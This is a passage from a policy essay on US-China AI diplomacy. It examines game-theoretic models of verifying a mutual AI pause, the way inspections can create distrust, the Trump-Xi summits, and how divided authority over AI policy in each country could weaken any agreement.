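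But the meeting makes a difference only if the quality of monitoring falls within a narrow range. If monitoring raised the payoff to only 1.4, the threshold would be 0.375, and neither impression would be enough to make the government sign. At 1.6, the figure in the INF example, it would sign without a meeting. For a government with this starting belief, a modest improvement in inspections is worth more than a successful summit.

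*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a harder case, in which neither government is sincere and each would prefer to develop AI secretly while the other pauses. In its example, a government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it gets ahead in secret, and 0.6 if its rival does. If inspectors catch a government cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. A 32% chance of detection is then enough to make cheating no better than pausing. Two leaders could therefore keep this agreement even if each believed, correctly, that the other would cheat if he could get away with it.

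A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement would also become harder to enforce over time, because computing power keeps growing during a pause and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's main example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, but less than 6 if it starts two years later. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the two countries were equally advanced and a six-month lead were decisive, no agreement would hold at Gan's baseline cost. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

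Leaders still have a role in Gan's model. Even with monitoring, both governments may race because each expects the other to. With Gan's payoffs and a 40% chance of detecting cheating in time, a government should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will. The rival's likely conduct matters more here than its character. Two leaders might raise each government's estimate to that level by publicly announcing a pause with inspections, even if they disliked each other.

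### When monitoring creates distrust

Monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach, because inspectors learn things unrelated to the agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares AI with biological technology, where the same equipment can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data centre may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. By checking its chips, a rival could learn how quickly the host country can gather computing power and where its weak points are.

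Daley thinks these problems can make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can worsen the cycle because it lets analysts infer more secrets from the same data. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, though he doubts that anyone can yet build one secure against a hostile state.

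Trust between leaders might help them accept whatever uncertainty remained. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check for secret nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. No scientist could say which number was right, because that was a political judgement about how much risk to accept. Two leaders who trusted each other might have settled on a number in between. Holmes and Wheeler think Kennedy and Khrushchev did trust each other by 1963, but the two leaders could not agree on a number, and the treaty their countries signed that year left out underground tests.

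Distrust of the monitoring equipment may be even harder for leaders to overcome. In January 2026 the US government required Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing before going to China. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants, this increased Chinese fears of tampering. The United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers by the Beijing summit in May, but Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late that month. Chinese engineers would have the same worry about American chips with built-in monitoring, and Xi's trust in Trump would not help them determine whether a chip was safe.

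### What should the leaders try to do?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI Dialogue to remain a modest exchange between technical experts, without trading concessions. Each side would explain how it finds and reduces particular risks, and the other could copy what it liked. The two sides would consider red lines only after this had restored "a minimum level of trust". As MacCarthy and Schonander describe it, trust comes from regular contact between officials, and leaders contribute mainly by authorising that contact.

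They also want the right people at the talks. At Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade disputes. Singer gives a similar account but is more hopeful about starting from a summit, because he thinks both governments now accept that the most extreme risks are real. He too rejects a "grand bargain", or any deal in which the United States would sell China better chips in return for promises about safety.

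A modest exchange largely avoids the problem of intentions, because it requires no promises that an insincere rival could exploit. For the same reason, it would do little to slow a race. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants the talks to lead to some limits on both countries. Experts could prepare for such limits without agreeing to them. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring system. That pace would be far too slow for AI, but the scientists' work suggests that rivals can cooperate on verification before their leaders trust each other.

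Sarah Kreps, of Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". A few weeks before the Washington summit in September, Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins". If he means this, better relations with Xi will not lead him to accept a limit on AI, because he wants his own country to win.

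Andrew Harding, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, worries that Trump will make concessions to protect the relationship. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) gives the example of arms sales to Taiwan, which Trump called "a very good negotiating chip" after the Beijing summit. In September, *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) reported that a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion, though officials insisted that policy had not changed. Harding also doubts that promises about AI safety will constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them.

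Harding's worry applies even if Xi deceives no one, because a leader who judges the other man correctly may still make concessions to keep a friendship he values. The evidence on AI is mixed, since Trump loosened chip controls after one friendly meeting and his government tightened them just before another. The friendliness also did not extend to the rest of the American government. After the Beijing summit, the US delegation had to throw away everything it had received in China, probably for fear of spying devices.

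The Fudan researchers are more hopeful about leaders' involvement, and see value in communication even when it produces no agreement. But they call chip sales the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, which conflicts with the American advocates' wish to keep chips out of the talks. An American president who sincerely wanted to cooperate on safety could still tighten chip controls for national security, and China could take that as evidence of insincerity.

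Wheeler's idea of security dilemma sensibility applies well here, because a meeting could help each leader see that the other might be acting out of fear. Trump could explain what the controls are for, and Xi could explain how they look from Beijing. But a government that meant to keep China permanently weak would also describe its controls as defensive, so Trump's explanation would not be credible unless it came with something the Chinese could check.

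### Do Trump and Xi control AI policy?

Trump can restrict AI quickly. In June 2026 his administration ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, and the company withdrew one it had released three days earlier. The government later lifted the restrictions on that model. But Congress was considering several bills to limit chip sales to China, which could take some decisions about those sales away from him. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the US government's new system for evaluating models as voluntary, contested and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it.

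Xi has no independent legislature to contend with, but authority over AI is divided in China too. Asia Society lists seven government bodies with a stake in AI, as well as the armed forces, and finds that none has clear responsibility for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. If Xi sincerely promised that Chinese companies would test their models for a particular danger, the promise could fail just because it was unclear who should check that they had.

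Politics at home could also weaken the leaders' understanding while both are still in office. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, reported that analysts thought the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could test it.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit. Nothing obliges the next president to honour a private understanding with Xi, and the talks that Biden and Xi started did not continue after the last change of president. Some proposals would take far longer than either man is likely to remain in office. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan discusses, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, when Xi would turn 87.

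A successor could more easily keep up an arrangement that already had trained staff, agreed definitions of an incident, and meters in data centres. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years to produce even loose arrangements, which would leave Trump little time to put them into practice.
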